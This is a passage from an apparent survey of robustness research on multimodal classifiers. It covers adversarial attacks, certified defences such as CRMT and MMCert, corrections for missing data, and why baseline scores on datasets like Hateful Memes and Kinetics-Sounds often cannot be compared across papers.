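Zhang and colleagues used their combined attack to retest mix-up, Tian and Xu's defence and three forms of adversarial training on Kinetics-Sounds. The adversarially trained models did better this time, by 10.9 points. The datasets and networks differ, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the reversal. But mix-up doesn't train a model on attacked examples, and its earlier advantage was over a form of adversarial training that gained only 0.017, so that result was not strong evidence that mix-up could replace such training.

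Their own defence is a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. Computing a separate perturbation for every moment of a clip is slow, so they divide the clip into segments, compute one perturbation from a sample of frames in each segment and apply it to the whole segment. They raise and lower the difficulty of the attacks in cycles during training. The method beats the next best defence, a certified training method, by 2.28 points on average. Part of this small lead may come from training on the same kind of attack that the test uses, whereas the ordinary adversarial training in the comparison uses PGD. Testing with an attack that none of the defences were trained on would rank them more fairly.

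### Why text needs a different budget

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.51, but cannot change a word by such a small amount. Models represent each word as a list of numbers, which an attacker could also change slightly, but the result would usually not match any real word. Attacks on text therefore replace, add or delete whole characters or words, and the natural budget is the number changed. This is an ℓ0 measure, which ignores the size of each change.

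A limit on the number of edits isn't enough to preserve a text's meaning, though. Adding "not" is a single edit that can reverse the meaning, while a longer rewording may leave it unchanged. As with corrupted captions, people therefore have to check that the correct label still applies.

Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, measured perturbations to both text and images by counting the parts removed. Their decoupling attack looks for the smallest removal from the image, the text or both that changes the model's answer. They designed it to find the parts that the fusion step depends on. They compared it with an established attack that makes small changes to pixels and with one that replaces words.

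The tests covered three models, using 250 examples from Hateful Memes and 1,000 from VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Pythia and the late-fusion model combine the outputs of separate encoders, while MMBT is a transformer that processes image features and words together.

| Model and dataset | Input removed, % | Success, decoupling, % | Success, pixel attack, % | Success, word attack, % |
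|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, VQA | 1.16 | 100 | 79.77 | 49.30 |
| Late fusion, Hateful Memes | 16.93 | 97.25 | 59.11 | 0 |
| MMBT, Hateful Memes | 5.73 | 83.33 | 47.19 | 0 |

Vishwamitra and colleagues also point out that the pixel attack altered between 94% and almost 100% of the input, and conclude that such attacks overestimate robustness. The success rates support that conclusion, but the share of input altered doesn't. The pixel attack is designed to keep each change small, whereas theirs is designed to make few changes, so each naturally does well on the measure it minimizes.

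Percentages that mix words and pixels are also hard to interpret. Deleting one word from the six-word sentence "Love the way you smell today" removes 17% of the text, while deleting one pixel from a 224-by-224 image removes 0.002% of the picture.

The word attack's score of zero on Hateful Memes seems to reflect a failed search more than robustness, because the decoupling attack changed the answer for some memes by changing only the text.

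Removing content can also make the original label wrong, especially for memes. If an attack removes whatever made a meme hateful, "not hateful" is the correct answer, but the test would count it as a successful attack. The benign confounders in Hateful Memes work in much the same way. The 83% and 97% may therefore include cases where the model was right, and only relabelling the altered memes would show how many.

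Vishwamitra and colleagues also tried adversarial training on MMBT. They made 247 altered memes, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. It learned to classify nearly all of those memes correctly but remained vulnerable to newly made ones. The result shows that training on a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough to protect the model. It provides little evidence about standard adversarial training, which computes new attacks throughout training as the model changes.

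Attackers may be able to fool a model with simple manual edits. Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *HateProof*, had people with little knowledge of the models make simple changes to memes, and found existing hateful-meme detectors highly vulnerable to them. For a moderation system, this is probably a more realistic test than a white-box attack, because most people who post memes can't compute a model's gradients. It is also harder to standardise, since the result depends on how skilled and persistent the people making the changes are.

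### Audio-visual models that answer in words

Similar attacks work on newer models that take sound, video and text as input and reply in text. In *SoundBreak* (2026), attacks that alter only the sound succeed up to 96% of the time. The most effective ones target the features that the sound encoder produces.

These attacks transfer poorly to models with other architectures or encoders, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues. The eight models in the earlier study share most of their components, which may explain the difference. If so, an attacker who doesn't know which sound encoder a product uses would have a much harder task than the 100% success rate suggests.

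*SoundBreak* also tests speech-recognition models, which respond mainly to the size of the distortion and much less to how the attacker designed it. Against such models, an attack may do little more damage than noise of the same strength. Random noise at the same ε is an easy control to add, and any paper that attributes the damage to the attack's design should include it.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) doesn't require perturbations to be small. The attacker has no access to the model's weights and adds spoken or written words that favour a wrong answer. The added speech can be audible, and the researchers separately examine how noticeable it is to people.

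The usual perturbation bound ε would be almost meaningless for an attack that adds clear speech to a clip, because the speech changes the recording far more than a typical bound allows, yet a person who hears the words can still tell what the clip shows. Better measures of the attack's strength would be the loudness of the speech relative to the soundtrack and the share of people who still answer correctly.

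## What can be proved about multimodal robustness

Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer on a particular input. The largest budget that the proof covers is the input's certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least the chosen budget.

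If a model scores 60% under the best known attack and has a certified accuracy of 35%, its accuracy against a perfect attacker is between 35% and 60%. For the 25% of examples that make up the gap, nobody has found either a successful attack or a proof of robustness. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) prefer certified defences because later attacks broke most defences supported only by tests. They name adversarial training as an exception.

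### From margins to a guaranteed radius

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a guaranteed radius for late-fusion networks with separate encoders and a linear classifier, the design that Tian and Xu used. They start from the correct class's lead over a rival class:

lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

The margin ζ is the distance between one modality's features and the boundary where that modality alone favours neither class. It is negative if the modality favours the wrong class. The fusion factor c measures how strongly the classifier weighs that modality when comparing the two classes, and β is the difference between the two classes' fixed offsets.

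The bound also needs a Lipschitz constant τ for each modality, which is the most that its margin can change per unit of change in the input. If an attacker changes the inputs by amounts d₁ and d₂, the lead falls by at most c₁τ₁d₁ + c₂τ₂d₂. The answer can change only when the lead reaches zero. For a given total size √(d₁² + d₂²), the attacker does most harm by dividing the change in proportion to the two values of cτ, so

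smallest successful change ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

If the attacker can alter only modality 1, the denominator is just c₁τ₁.

Suppose a model distinguishes chopping wood from tap dancing using one number for the sound and one for the frame. Its encoders pass these numbers on unchanged, so both values of τ are 1, and β is 0. In one clip of chopping wood, the margins are 2 for the sound and 4 for the frame. The table compares three invented models that all have a lead of 20 on this clip.

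| Fusion factors (sound, frame) | Radius, both altered | Radius, sound altered | Radius, frame altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 4.47 | 10 | 5 |
| 4, 3 | 4.00 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 8, 1 | 2.48 | 2.5 | 20 |

The radii are exact here because the models are linear. In the second model, lowering the sound by 3.2 and the frame by 2.4 is a change of total size 4 and reduces the lead to 20 − 12.8 − 7.2 = 0.

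The third model gets 16 of its 20 points from the sound. An attacker needs to change the sound by only 2.5 and gains almost nothing by also altering the frame. If the sound encoder were also twice as sensitive, a change of 1.25 could be enough.

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce models like the third one. Once one modality predicts the label well, the network learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. The classifier also gives the preferred modality a larger fusion factor, which magnifies the effect of any damage to that modality.

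However, the choice of units partly determines which modality counts as the weak point. If the third model stored its sound in units that made every number ten times larger, the same physical change would also measure ten times larger. The radius for the sound would become 25, and the frame would then look like the weak point. The equal budgets in the previous section have the same problem.

### One training change against deletion and attack

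Their remedy, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), first trains the network with an extra penalty that enlarges the margin of the weaker modality. It then freezes the encoders and adjusts only the weights given to each modality, to raise the average guaranteed radius.

They tested it on another version of Kinetics-Sounds, with 31 classes, about 22,000 clips and three frames per clip. They used two attacks, PGD and FGM (a one-step attack similar to FGSM), with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 when attacking one input or 0.5 when attacking both together. Each pair in the table gives accuracy under FGM, then PGD. Gradient blending is an earlier method that strengthens the learning of each modality.

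| Training | Clean, % | Sound missing, % | Video missing, % | Sound attacked, % | Video attacked, % | Both attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 23.0 | 48.0 | 14.3 / 11.0 | 61.6 / 61.6 | 28.8 / 26.8 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 19.5 / 15.7 | 65.8 / 65.6 | 37.1 / 34.4 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 39.0 / 36.9 | 63.3 / 63.2 | 51.4 / 50.7 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 38.4 / 32.7 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 49.1 / 46.8 |
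| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2 | 62.6 | 54.7 | 48.8 / 46.4 | 70.3 / 69.8 | 60.8 / 60.2 |

The ordinary network relies mainly on sound, although video was the more useful modality in Tian and Xu's experiments. The CRMT row shows that, after that training, the network scores slightly higher with only video than with only sound. This suggests that the video was informative but the ordinary network had not learned to use it.

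In the middle rows, some methods improve robustness to attack much more than robustness to deletion, or the other way round. Adversarial training raises accuracy by 26 points when PGD attacks the sound but by only 3 when the sound is missing. Gradient blending raises it by 5 points under attack and 20 when the sound is missing. CRMT raises it by 22 points under attack and 36 when the sound is missing, so on this dataset a single training change can help with both.

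Part of that gain comes from higher clean accuracy. If only accuracy above chance (3.2% for 31 classes) is counted, the loss from missing sound falls from 68% to 23%, and the loss from PGD on the sound falls from 87% to 59%. The loss from missing video stays at 27%, and the loss from PGD on the video rises from 4% to 10%. The bound predicts a rise like this, because a network that uses the video more can lose more accuracy when someone alters it.

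The results are weaker on the other two datasets. UCF101 contains videos of 101 human actions. The two modalities are ordinary frames and optical flow, which records movement between frames, and the attacks alter both.

| Training | UCF101 clean, % | UCF101 FGM / PGD, % | VGGSound clean, % | VGGSound FGM / PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.6 / 43.1 | 49.6 | 15.7 / 5.6 |
| Adversarial | 72.8 | 60.9 / 59.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 / 40.9 |
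| CRMT | 78.9 | 51.5 / 43.3 | 52.6 | 24.8 / 12.4 |
| CRMT and adversarial | 75.9 | 61.4 / 60.2 | 53.8 | 42.2 / 41.4 |

CRMT alone hardly changes accuracy under attack on UCF101, and on VGGSound its accuracy remains far below that of adversarial training. Adding it to adversarial training raises accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD on Kinetics-Sounds but by at most half a point on UCF101 and VGGSound. The benefit of CRMT probably depends on how much useful information the ordinary network left unused.

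### Food-101, where text dominates

For UPMC Food-101, Yang and colleagues joined a picture transformer to the language model BERT.

| Training | Clean, % | PGD on picture, % | Picture missing, % | Text missing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2 | 72.8 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| CRMT | 82.6 | 73.1 | 77.8 | 7.6 |

The ordinary network loses 4 points without the picture and almost its entire score without the text. CRMT raises the score without text by less than 3 points. Ma and colleagues' image-only ViLT reached 71.5% on this dataset, so the pictures contain plenty of information that neither of these networks can use when the text is missing. Yang and colleagues attribute CRMT's limited effect to the large gap in performance between text and pictures.

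An attacked picture also does more harm than a missing one, by about 5 points in both rows. The analysis predicts that attacks on the text would do even more harm, but this experiment included attacks only on the picture, so it doesn't test this prediction.

### Whether the name "certifiable" is earned

The inequality is sound, but using it as a certificate requires a value of τ that holds for every input within the claimed radius. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that computing this constant is demanding. An estimate from a sample of inputs could be too low, which would make the radius too large.

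The calculation must also cover every rival class. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 20 points with a denominator of 5, and the third-place class by 24 points with a denominator of 12. The runner-up gives a radius of 4, but the third-place class gives a radius of only 2, so checking the runner-up alone would overstate the guarantee.

The simple formula also assumes that each margin depends on one modality. An extended version adds terms for networks whose modalities interact earlier. In one such network on Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT raised accuracy under PGD only from 32.1% to 33.6%.

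The results tables report accuracy under particular attacks, not the share of clips that CRMT provably protects. The closest measure is a plot of "safe" clips at different radii, but it covers only models trained the ordinary way. CRMT is better described as training guided by a bound, because its published results are no more certified than those of any other defence tested with PGD.

### Guarantees from random samples

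Wang and colleagues obtain a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Their method, MMCert, randomly samples a few elements from each modality, such as video frames and audio measurements, and uses the network to classify the sample. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

A sample that misses every altered element is the same as it was before the attack. If modality i has n_i elements, the method keeps k_i and the attacker alters r_i, the chance of such a sample is

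q = ∏ C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can lower the winner's vote share by at most 1 − q and raise a rival's by the same amount. The answer is therefore safe if the winner leads by at least 2(1 − q), apart from a negligible rounding term.

The MMCert paper tested its method on RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of acted emotions. Each sample kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio elements. With eight altered elements in each modality, the chance q that a sample contains none of them is about 0.61, so certification requires the top label to lead the runner-up by 78 percentage points. MMCert still certified correct answers on more than 40% of the test clips. An earlier method that samples from both modalities as a single pool certified none.

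With ten altered elements in each modality, MMCert's certified accuracy fell to zero. Certifying a clip then requires the winning emotion to lead by about 93 percentage points. MMCert drew only 100 samples per clip, and with eight possible emotions, even a unanimous vote proves only that the winner's share is at least about 91% at the paper's confidence level. The zero is therefore a result of the number of samples and is little evidence about the clips themselves.

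The guarantee is also much weaker for sound than for video. The number of audio elements corresponds to 3.6 seconds of sound at 22,050 measurements a second, so ten altered elements would last less than half a millisecond. It offers no protection against FGSM, which slightly alters every measurement, so any sample of them would include altered ones.

### A joint guarantee for memes

Separate robustness guarantees for images and text do not guarantee robustness when both change. In the invented model with fusion factors 4 and 3, the answer stays the same after a change of 4.9 to the sound alone or 6.6 to the frame alone. Together, these changes lower the lead by 39.4 points, nearly twice the amount needed to change the answer.

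*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same point for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and bounds how far an attack can shift the results. It then derives a joint guarantee for a method that adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces text tokens (words or parts of words). The guarantee covers every combination of up to d token changes and an image change of ℓ2 size up to ε.

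They tested it on 400 examples made from Hateful Memes, using LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. LLaVA-Guard classifies each example's text and picture as safe separately but unsafe together. They also removed the printed words from the pictures, a step that was not reported for the deletion tests described earlier.

With three tokens appended and a picture change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at the lower of two noise levels. With five or more tokens, almost nothing could be certified. On the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful guarantee, the joint method certified an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for text-only smoothing. With one token appended, it certified an average picture change of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for picture-only smoothing. These averages leave out the 300 hardest examples.

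The guarantee is much weaker when the attacker can replace words anywhere in the text, covering an average of 0.33 replaced tokens. A large average would be a bad sign, because changing a word or two can make a hateful meme harmless, and the prediction should then change.

The system calls a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. Four unsafe results in 10,000 copies are enough to establish this at the chosen confidence level. Such a low threshold makes "unsafe" verdicts easy to certify, so these figures need to be read alongside the rate of false alarms on harmless memes.

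Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style sampling on the same examples, and it certified none of them. This is unsurprising for memes that are unsafe only when image and text are combined, because a small sample of each seldom preserves the combination. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that existing certificates suit individual components best, and that certifying fusion, text generation and instruction-following from end to end remains difficult.

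### When missing data hides a modality's value

Proofs can also correct estimates of how much a modality contributes. The deletion tests described earlier mostly remove inputs at random, but real inputs often go missing for a reason. Choi and colleagues use three standard terms for the possibilities, which a car's laser scanner can illustrate:

- Data are missing completely at random if the scanner fails by pure chance.
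- They are missing at random, a confusing name, if failures depend only on something recorded, such as fog visible in the video.
- They are missing not at random if failures depend on something unrecorded, such as the temperature.

Dropping incomplete examples is harmless only if they are incomplete purely by chance. Choi and colleagues show this with 10,000 pairs of random bits. The label is 1 if the two bits differ, so neither bit alone helps predict it. They hide the second bit and the label in 80% of the pairs whose first bit is 1 and in 20% of those whose first bit is 0.

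About 5,000 complete pairs remain, and the first bit is 0 in 4,000 of them. When the first bit is 0, the label equals the second bit, so the second bit seems to predict the label. Its AUROC is 0.80 on the complete pairs, compared with 0.49 on the full data.

Their correction gives each complete example a weight of 1 / (1 − p), where p is its probability of being incomplete. Pairs that start with 0 get a weight of 1.25 and those that start with 1 get 5, so each group again counts as 5,000 pairs. With these weights in both training and testing, the AUROC of the second bit returns to 0.49. The method is meant to estimate correctly what each modality would contribute if it were always available, not to make the model more accurate.

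They also divide the information about the label into parts that the modalities share, parts unique to one modality, and a complementary part that requires both. For the bits, the complementary part is 0.99 on the full data, 0.62 when only complete pairs are counted, and 0.96 with the correction.

For Hateful Memes, they used 9,000 labelled memes and hid 30% to 70% of the texts. Each text's chance of being hidden depended on its picture. The uncorrected and corrected estimates differed little for most of the missing rates. The table gives the results with 70% of the texts hidden.

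| Estimate | Text AUROC | Image AUROC | Both AUROC | Unique to image | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All memes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Complete memes, uncorrected | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Complete memes, corrected | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The uncorrected estimate shows no complementary information in a dataset built to require both modalities. The correction recovers part of this information and removes most of the image's false advantage. However, it does not improve the AUROC scores, and the image still appears more useful than it is.

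In a hospital dataset of 98,397 patients, only 12.8% had a chest X-ray as well as an electrocardiogram. The correction reduced the X-rays' unique share of the information about structural heart disease from about 5% to 1.8%, which weakens the case for taking more X-rays for this purpose.

The correction requires every kind of example to have some chance of being complete. If memes with a certain kind of picture never came with text, no weighting of the complete examples could represent them. Low chances also make the estimate unstable, since a complete example that had a 1% chance of being complete counts as 100 examples.

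The correction also fails when data are missing not at random. When Choi and colleagues let the hidden values determine what was missing, the corrected AUROC scores for the bits were as wrong as the uncorrected ones. Nobody can tell from the observed data alone whether data are missing in this way, so researchers have to judge from what they know about how the data were collected. Choi and colleagues urge researchers to keep incomplete examples when building datasets, because the weights can't be estimated without them.

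## Whether results from different papers can be compared

Papers that introduce a robustness method usually report its score beside those of earlier methods. The score reported for the same earlier method on the same dataset can differ by several points between papers. For one widely used baseline, this difference is larger than most of the gains later papers claim over it.

### One baseline in five papers

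Missing-aware prompts, the trained vectors that tell a frozen ViLT which input is missing, are a common baseline for incomplete images and text. Four later papers give their own scores for them on Hateful Memes, with 70% of the examples incomplete in both training and testing:

- *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* (2024) reruns the released code and averages over five random seeds.
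- *MuAP* (2024) trains image prompts and text prompts in alternating steps.
- *Deep Correlated Prompting for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2024) proposes DCP, which computes each layer's prompts from those of the layer before. The baseline in its main comparison is a version rebuilt on CLIP.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Dynamic Prompt Tuning for Incomplete Multimodal Learning* (2025) proposes RAGPT, which looks up similar examples and uses them to fill in the missing input.

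The table gives the AUROC of missing-aware prompts in each paper. The last column gives the score of each paper's new method when both kinds of input can be missing.

| Paper | Encoder | Text missing | Image missing | Both missing | New method, both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, input-level | ViLT | 59.11 | 63.06 | 66.07 | – |
| Original, attention-level | ViLT | 62.17 | 62.34 | 64.55 | – |
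| *Missing Modality Prediction* | ViLT | 58.54 | 65.54 | 61.52 | 65.17 |
| *MuAP*, input-level | ViLT | 61.01 | 62.34 | 63.53 | 64.76 |
| *MuAP*, attention-level | ViLT | 61.77 | 63.30 | 62.56 | 64.76 |
| DCP | CLIP | 61.12 | 63.24 | 65.04 | 66.08 |
| RAGPT | ViLT | 58.62 | 60.16 | 58.89 | 63.47 |

The baseline's score varies by 3.6 points with text missing, 5.4 with images missing and 7.2 with both. In the last condition, the new methods beat their own paper's input-level or only baseline figure by 3.7, 1.2, 1.0 and 4.6 points. But three of the four score below the 66.07 that the baseline has in its original paper, and DCP is ahead of it by 0.01. (DCP built on ViLT scores 66.68.)

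The evidence for progress is stronger when only text is missing, because RAGPT then scores 64.10, about two points above the better of the two original versions.

The papers also state their gains in different units. RAGPT's reported 7.55% improvement with text missing is a relative gain, equal to 4.5 points over the best earlier method in its table. *MuAP* reports an average improvement of 1.94% on this dataset, but that figure is the relative gain in the both-missing case alone. The average gain in its table is 1.7 points over input-level prompts.

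### Where the spread comes from

The highest and lowest scores in every baseline column both come from ViLT, and the CLIP version lies between them, so the choice of encoder alone does not explain the differences in scores.

Scores depend on which memes are used for testing. *Deep Correlated Prompting for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* reports validation and test scores for the same models, and the baseline scores 2.1 to 2.5 points higher on the test set than on the validation set. The paper's method, DCP, beats the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points on the test set, so evaluating on a different split can change a score by more than the new method does.

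The test set for hateful memes differs between papers. *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023) had no labels for the test split, and Choi and colleagues used the 9,000 labelled memes in one public copy of the dataset. RAGPT's paper lists 8,500 memes for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, which totals 10,500, but the same table gives the dataset's size as 10,000.

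Random seeds also affect results. In *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning*, the seed determines which examples lose an input and which input they lose. The result of a single run therefore depends on which inputs happened to be deleted, as well as on chance variation in training.

Tuning may explain the RAGPT paper's low figures for the baseline. In that paper, every model could use the full training data while the 70% missing rate was simulated, which should have helped. RAGPT was trained at a tenth of the learning rate used in the original missing-aware prompts paper. If the baseline was trained at that rate too, it may have learned too little. None of these papers changes the split, seed and tuning one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

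### Copied rows and confused metrics

Some agreement between papers comes from copying. *Learning from Reliable Latent Prompts for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2026) gives the baseline 61.12 with text missing, the same figure as the DCP paper. Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also give this figure in their paper on *AOEPT*, a method that builds prompts from a summary of the training data. *Synergistic Prompting for Robust Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2025) also repeats other baseline scores from the DCP paper to the second decimal. Independent training runs are unlikely to match this closely, so these papers together provide only one measurement of the baseline.

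Copying scores saves computation and is harmless if the new method runs under identical conditions. The results of Lang and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. On Hateful Memes, their plain CLIP model, which has no prompts designed for missing inputs, scores 62.70 when 70% of the texts are missing and 68.38 when 90% are. At 90%, it beats the copied scores of missing-aware prompts (57.21) and DCP (62.08). Lang and colleagues write that existing prompting methods improve on the plain model, but at 90% only one of the five earlier methods does. Their own method scores 70.53, 13 points above missing-aware prompts and 2 above plain CLIP.

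On MM-IMDb with ViLT, one paper reports that its method beats missing-aware prompts by 2.2 to 5.3 points, based on the paper's own figures for both methods. The newer method scores 37.5 with text missing, 42.2 with images missing and 39.9 with both missing. The original paper on missing-aware prompts reports 39.2, 46.3 and 42.7, so the older method wins all three comparisons if its originally published scores are used.

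Their table also seems to contain a copying error, because DCP and RAGPT have identical scores in all three conditions on MM-IMDb with 90% of the inputs missing.

The same metric name can refer to different metrics in different papers. RAGPT's paper uses "F1-M" for micro F1, which pools all genre assignments and so gives common genres more weight, while Lang and colleagues use it for macro F1. With 70% of the texts missing on MM-IMDb, RAGPT with ViLT has an F1-M of 55.16 in its own paper and 36.19 in theirs. A reader who missed the definitions would mistake this 19-point gap for a failed replication.

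### What unequal clean scores do to a drop

On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu report a clean score of 72.42%, and Li and colleagues report 86.5% on a version with different classes and clips. The same loss in points would therefore be a smaller relative drop for Li and colleagues' network.

Even if both networks had labelled the same clips, their drops in accuracy would be hard to compare. The more accurate network's extra correct answers are probably on harder clips, which damage is likely to affect first. Suppose both networks are right on the same 72.42% of clips, and the better one is also right on another 14.08%. Noise then makes each network get a fifth of the shared clips wrong, and makes the better one get four-fifths of its extra clips wrong. The better network loses about 30% of its correct answers and the other loses 20%, although noise affects them equally on the shared clips.

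| | Clean, % | With noise, % | Drop, points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | 72.4 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 20% |
| Better network | 86.5 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 30% |

The network that is more accurate on clean clips looks more fragile by both measures, even though it is still more accurate under noise and does equally well on the clips that both networks label correctly before noise is added. Scoring the networks on only those clips would show this. That comparison requires the same clips, the same classes and a list of each network's answers, so it can't be made from the two papers' summary scores.

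Under an attack on the sound, accuracy drops by 0.9 points for Li and colleagues' network and by at least 36 points for Tian and Xu's. These drops are even less comparable, because the attack budgets also differ. Even after adjusting for clean accuracy, the two figures would not measure the same property of audio-visual models.

### How much of a gap is chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent examples, the usual 95% interval is

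p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Test set | Examples | Accuracy, % | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVE | 402 | 70 | ±4.5 |
| MIT-MUSIC | 104 | 50 | ±9.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu | 3,103 | 50 | ±1.8 |

For AUROC, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±2.4 points for a score of 65 on 2,000 memes, half of them hateful, and about ±4.8 points on 500. So if two papers test on different memes, a 2-point gap between their scores is weak evidence that one method is better.

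A paired comparison on the same examples is usually sharper, because it removes the luck of getting an easy or hard test set. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. The evidence comes from b, the number that only the first model gets right, and c, the number that only the second gets right. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then roughly

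(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Tian and Xu's audio-visual network labels 92 of the 104 MIT-MUSIC test videos correctly and their frame-only network 85, a difference of 6.7 points. If the two results are treated as coming from separate samples, the interval on that difference is ±9.6 points, so it could easily be chance. If adding sound corrected seven labels and made no correct label wrong, the paired interval is only ±4.8 points, and the gain is probably real. If it corrected twelve and made five wrong, the paired interval is ±7.7 points, and the gain is uncertain. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so a reader needs the networks' answers for each video to tell them apart.

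Pairing also works for adversarial tests, because each network's altered clips come from the same originals. Li and colleagues' 0.9-point loss is about 14 of 1,504 clips, well within the ±1.7-point margin on their clean score. But an attack rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, so most of the changed answers probably went from right to wrong, and the small drop is likely real.

None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Measuring it requires several runs, which few of these papers report. Of the five papers in the baseline table, only *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* averages its scores for missing-aware prompts over several seeds. The RAGPT team retrained its method and the best earlier one five times to calculate p-values. The main results tables of the other three papers give one score per condition, without a spread. Breiteneder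 and colleagues used three seeds and five-fold cross-validation in their work on harmful memes. These papers are too few to estimate how often the whole field reports several runs.

RAGPT's p-values are all below 0.0001, but p-values from repeated runs show only that the gap between two methods, as the researchers configured them, is larger than the variation between runs. The p-values could be this low even if the researchers configured the earlier method poorly.

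### Tuning for the test condition

Knowing during training which inputs will be missing at test time can improve scores more than any of the methods above. *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* tests missing-aware prompts on Food-101 with 70% of the images missing. They score 86.5% after training with images missing, but 27.6% after training with texts missing. On Hateful Memes, the same change in training lowers the score from 65.5 to 55.7.

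This probably happens because the prompts for text-only examples keep their random starting values when training includes no such examples, and the model then uses those prompts on most of the test set. Training with both text-only and image-only examples brings the Food-101 score back to 85.7%. Experiments that always use the same pattern of missing inputs in training and testing would not reveal this failure.

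Choosing a new method's settings by their score on the damaged test set gives it a subtler advantage. Suppose five settings are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the five will score about 1.2 points above their mean on average. If the researcher runs the baseline with only one setting, the new method gains about 1.2 points from this selection alone, which is about as much as several of the improvements claimed on Hateful Memes.

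Comparisons are fairer when researchers choose settings on damaged validation data and give the baseline the same number of tuning attempts. The DCP paper uses the MM-IMDb validation set for its experiments on prompt design. Even then, if a method is tuned on the exact corruption or missing rate used in the test, its score measures performance on expected damage. For an engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong, results on kinds of damage left out of both training and tuning are more useful.

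### Test examples that the encoder has already seen

Most of these models start from a pretrained encoder whose training data may include test examples. AVE's videos come from AudioSet, so an encoder pretrained on AudioSet may have been trained on AVE's test clips unless someone removed them. If researchers make a new train-test split of Kinetics-Sounds, a video encoder pretrained on the full Kinetics collection may have been trained on some of the new test clips and their labels. Food-101's pictures come from Google Image Search, and an encoder pretrained on captioned web images could have been trained on some of them paired with the dish's name.

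Overlap between training and test data raises the clean score, but it could make the drop under noise look smaller or larger. Suppose an encoder has memorised a tenth of the test clips and gets all of them right without noise, while its accuracy on the rest is 70% without noise and 50% with it. The clean score is 73%. If the encoder still gets every memorised clip right with noise, the noisy score is 55%, and the drop of 18 points makes the model look more robust than the true drop of 20 would. If accuracy on the memorised clips also falls to 50%, the drop is 23 points and the model looks less robust.

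Ordinary duplicates cause the same problem. Breiteneder and colleagues report that the political half of HarMeme originally had duplicate memes across its training set and its validation or test sets. Its creators later released a corrected version. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be listed in the same table, because a model could have done well on the old one by memorizing memes from the training set.

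Exact copies are easy to remove with file fingerprints, but finding cropped or recompressed copies requires a similarity search. When the pretraining data are secret, the best available check is a test set collected after the encoder was trained.

### Do synthetic tests predict natural failures?

Almost all results in this literature come from inputs that researchers damaged themselves. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) still simulates real-world change with 15 visual distortions, six audio disturbances and deleted inputs.

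Taori and colleagues found that making image models more robust to synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often made them little or no more robust to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. The main exception among the techniques they studied was training on larger and more varied data, which sometimes helped. A model's rank on a corruption benchmark is therefore poor evidence of its rank on new photographs.

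There is less multimodal evidence. Breiteneder and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested two models on COVID-19 memes both with deleted text and with errors from a real OCR program. The table gives F1 scores for three degrees of harm.

| Model | Correct text | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | All deleted | OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENTA | 52.1 | 43.6 | 37.6 | 16.6 | 40.8 |
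| Their network | 54.2 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 |

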